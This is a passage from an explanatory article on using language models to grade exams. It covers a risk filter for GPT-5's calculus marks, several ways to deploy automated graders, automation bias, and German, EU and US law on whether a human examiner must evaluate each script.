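The researchers then filtered the marks. A statistical model used all of GPT-5's marks to estimate each student's ability and each rubric item's difficulty, and from these the chance that the student would earn the point:

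chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. The risk of accepting a mark is the gap between GPT-5's score for the item, from 0 to 1, and the student's chance of earning the point. If that chance is 90%, the risk is 0.1 when GPT-5 awards the point and 0.9 when it withholds it, in which case a person should check the mark.

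| Filter | Items accepted without a person | R² with the assistants' marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | .85 |
| Risk of at most .3 | 81% | .89 |
| Risk of at most .2, and GPT-5 gave at least a tenth of the credit | about 30% | .95 |

The strictest filter reached what Kortemeyer and colleagues call "human-level" accuracy, but left about 70% of the items for people to grade. The researchers treated every assistant's decision as correct and don't report how closely two assistants would have agreed, so "human-level" is less precise than it sounds. Part of the extra work came from sending people every item that GPT-5 had marked wrong. This is a valuable safeguard because no student loses a whole point without a human decision.

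The looser filter has no such safeguard. In one script, a strong student made a sign error in the first step and then calculated correctly from the wrong result. The assistant gave credit for the later work, but GPT-5, which generally could not award such follow-on points, did not. The filter flagged the script because the student usually did well. If a weak student had made the same error, GPT-5's zeros would have matched expectations, and the looser filter could have accepted them unread. In a German law exam, those zeros would penalise one mistake twice, which the courts forbid.

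More recent tests still show a need for human graders. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), which covers quizzes by nearly 800 calculus students at the University of California, Irvine, found that an AI system handled most routine problems and greatly reduced manual grading, but still had trouble giving partial credit consistently and deciding when to call in a person. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the software correctly recognised 188 of 192 full-credit answers on a handwritten university exam, and all four failures were on a drawing task. Full-credit answers are the easiest to compare with a solution, so this result doesn't show how well the software would grade a partly correct argument.

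### Four ways to use an automated grader

| Arrangement | Who decides the mark | Gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | No mark counts | Quick comments on work that a teacher might never have time to read | A generous mark gives false confidence |
| Discrepancy check | The examiner, who grades first | Finds slips that one grader would miss | Misses errors that both make |
| Second grader | The examiner and the software together | Saves up to half the readings in double grading | The software's errors enter the mark |
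| Sole grader | The software | Saves nearly all human grading | An error can stand unless the candidate objects |

Practice feedback has the best ratio of benefit to harm. Nagl reports that individual feedback raises law students' grades, and the American Bar Association now requires every course in the first third of a law degree to include at least one assessment for feedback. No one has tested whether feedback written by a model improves legal skill, and German law students tended to prefer a tutor's comments. A student who practises against one rubric may also learn to satisfy it without learning much law.

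A discrepancy check adds to grading time. A professor who spends 250 hours grading 1,000 scripts needs another 25 to reread the 10% where her grades and the software's differ most, but she may catch mistakes. Nagl reports that when Cope and colleagues reviewed the largest discrepancies in their American exams, they found errors by both the professor and the model.

Using software as the second grader saves more time. If a reading takes 15 minutes, two people need 500 hours to grade 1,000 answers, plus 50 hours if a fifth of the answers go to a third reader. With software, one person needs 250 hours for the first reading. Even if disagreements doubled, third readings would add only 100 hours, for a total of 350 hours instead of 550. However, double grading can't reveal blind spots that the software shares with the examiner.

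The accountancy exam came close to the fourth arrangement because the program alone scored most of the written responses. But it did so for only a small part of one section, and people regraded near the pass mark. Nagl found no study that validates grading without an examiner for exams that count towards a qualification.

AI grading doesn't always save money. *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024) puts its cost at $7 per exam, about the same as paying a teaching assistant $20 an hour for 20 minutes. That is a 2024 price for one system. An exam board should count the cost of checking the grades as well as running the model.

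### Whether examiners correct a confident mistake

A common compromise is for the software to propose a mark and a person to approve or change it. This protects candidates only if the person notices when the proposal is wrong. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024) lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the significant challenges of AI in testing. Human graders who have seen a colleague's mark move their own towards it, and a fluent explanation from the software for every criterion may influence them more than a mark alone.

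Nobody has tested this for law exams, according to Nagl. Researchers could do so with the failed Polish judgments that GPT-4o scored highly. They could have a group of examiners grade one of these judgments, with a randomly chosen half seeing GPT-4o's proposed mark and explanation. If fewer examiners who saw the proposal failed the judgment, the proposal would have weakened their review. The researchers should mix such cases with correct proposals, because an examiner who expects a trick will read more carefully than one who has just approved forty sound marks in a row.

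Nagl recommends that examiners form their own view before they see the software's grade. This should reduce the software's influence on their grade, but it also removes most of the time saving, since they have already done the grading by then.

### German law requires a human examiner

In Germany, the Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2002 that examiners must personally and directly read each script and evaluate it independently. If a candidate raises substantiated objections, the same examiners must reconsider their evaluation. Under a 2019 ruling, no other body can do this for them, and written reasons for the original grade do not replace this reconsideration.

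The filter from the calculus exam would therefore be unlawful in a German state exam, even at its strictest setting, because nobody would read the accepted items. Nagl concludes that examiners may use a model's grade as a draft but not to decide which scripts they read. Rerunning the model wouldn't count as reconsideration, because an examiner who had merely approved its proposal would have no evaluation of her own to reconsider.

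Software can still give practice feedback, which doesn't affect an official grade, or run a discrepancy check, which leaves the decision with the examiner. But German courts let assistants mark scripts in advance only where the exam procedure provides for it, and they require features that shape the result, such as the number of examiners, to be fixed by rule. Nagl argues by analogy that exam regulations should also mention any software that influences the assessment. That seems right, because otherwise two candidates in the same exam could face different procedures without knowing it.

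### European data protection and AI law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A failed licensing exam has such effects. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. None of these exceptions would remove the separate German duty of personal evaluation.

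In 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it to make a decision. This weakens an exam board's argument that a human decides each grade by signing it, because under the ruling the automated decision can happen before the signer has done anything.

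Suppose a model proposes a 3 for a script, and a pass requires a 4. One examiner glances at the explanation and clicks "accept". Another reads the script, considers whether the argument was defensible and also arrives at a 3. The candidate gets the same grade, but the first examiner may have left the decision to the model. How much review is enough remains unsettled. If a decision is solely automated, the candidate may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind it. Scripts and examiners' comments are personal data, so a university needs a legal basis and a contract before it sends them to a model provider.

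The EU's AI Act regulates the grading system as well as the decision. It classes AI intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, so it may be used only under certain conditions. The company that provides the system must manage risks, document and log its operation, and make it accurate and hard to manipulate. A university that uses the system must appoint competent people with the authority to overrule it, keep the logs, and tell candidates that it is being used. A public university must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. Candidates may ask what role the system played in a decision about them.

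These duties apply from 2 December 2027, after the EU postponed them. The Act doesn't cover systems built and used only for research, and some systems that just prepare a human evaluation may fall outside the high-risk class. Nagl thinks a system that proposes grades is unlikely to qualify for this second exemption, since the proposed grade influences the decision that follows.

In his survey, Nagl finds no comparable set of rules in American law. US courts defer to the academic judgment of faculty, so a student who thinks a professor graded an essay too harshly has little chance of persuading a judge to change the mark. Nagl infers from cases about human grading that a professor must still evaluate the work substantively when a model assists. The reasoning is persuasive, because deference to expert judgment makes sense only if an expert has exercised that judgment, but a court might decide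 differently.

### Would machine grading be fairer?

Eric Posner, one of Cope's co-authors, thinks it probably would. He told the University of Chicago Law School that exams have no objectively correct grade, only "a distribution of reasonable grades". He expects AI to be more consistent and "therefore fair" because it doesn't tire or drift as human graders do. He also thinks grades with less human error would be more legitimate, but he sees AI as a supplement to professors for now.

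The wide spread of human marks in the Munich experiments supports his case. Posner also points out that researchers can test a model for bias. They could have it grade thousands of scripts twice, once as written and once in simpler English with the same legal content. No examiner could do that without growing tired or recognising the scripts.

But consistency is only one part of fairness. A model that always overlooks a defensible argument disadvantages every candidate who makes it, and may do so across the whole country, whereas a harsh examiner harms only the candidates she grades. Critics in the Korean debate similarly warn that the objectivity of AI-assisted grading depends on how people design the system.

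Daniel Schwarcz, another of Cope's co-authors, objects to letting AI grade first, however accurate it is. Students expect a person to grade their exams, he told the ABA Journal, and it is unfair to change that without their agreement. He also said that many universities make students disclose their own use of AI, so professors should disclose theirs. Daniel Linna of Northwestern, who doesn't grade with AI himself, wants to move past rules that prohibit AI or require its disclosure, because AI tools are now built into so much other software.

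Linna's point works for a spell-checker but is weak for a grade, because students have much more reason to care whether anyone read their exam than which program formatted the comments. Disclosure is also easy, and omitting it can cause disputes. Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025) reports that the justices demanded an explanation after learning that the State Bar had used AI to draft questions for the February 2025 bar exam. That dispute concerned questions, and candidates would presumably care more about undisclosed AI grading.

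Disclosure alone doesn't tell a candidate who is responsible for a grading mistake. When a German examiner wrongly rejects a defensible solution, the candidate can object, and that examiner has to reconsider the decision. When a model makes the error and a professor has only spot-checked the results, the professor is responsible for a judgment she never made, and the model's provider knows nothing about the exam.

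Scores from INCITE, the older medical software, were easier to review on appeal. They depended on which phrases the program had found or missed, so a physician could see "up all night with a cough" in the note and conclude that the program should have counted it. A language model would probably have recognised the phrase, but its written explanation may not show how it arrived at the mark, so on appeal someone has to read the answer and grade it again.
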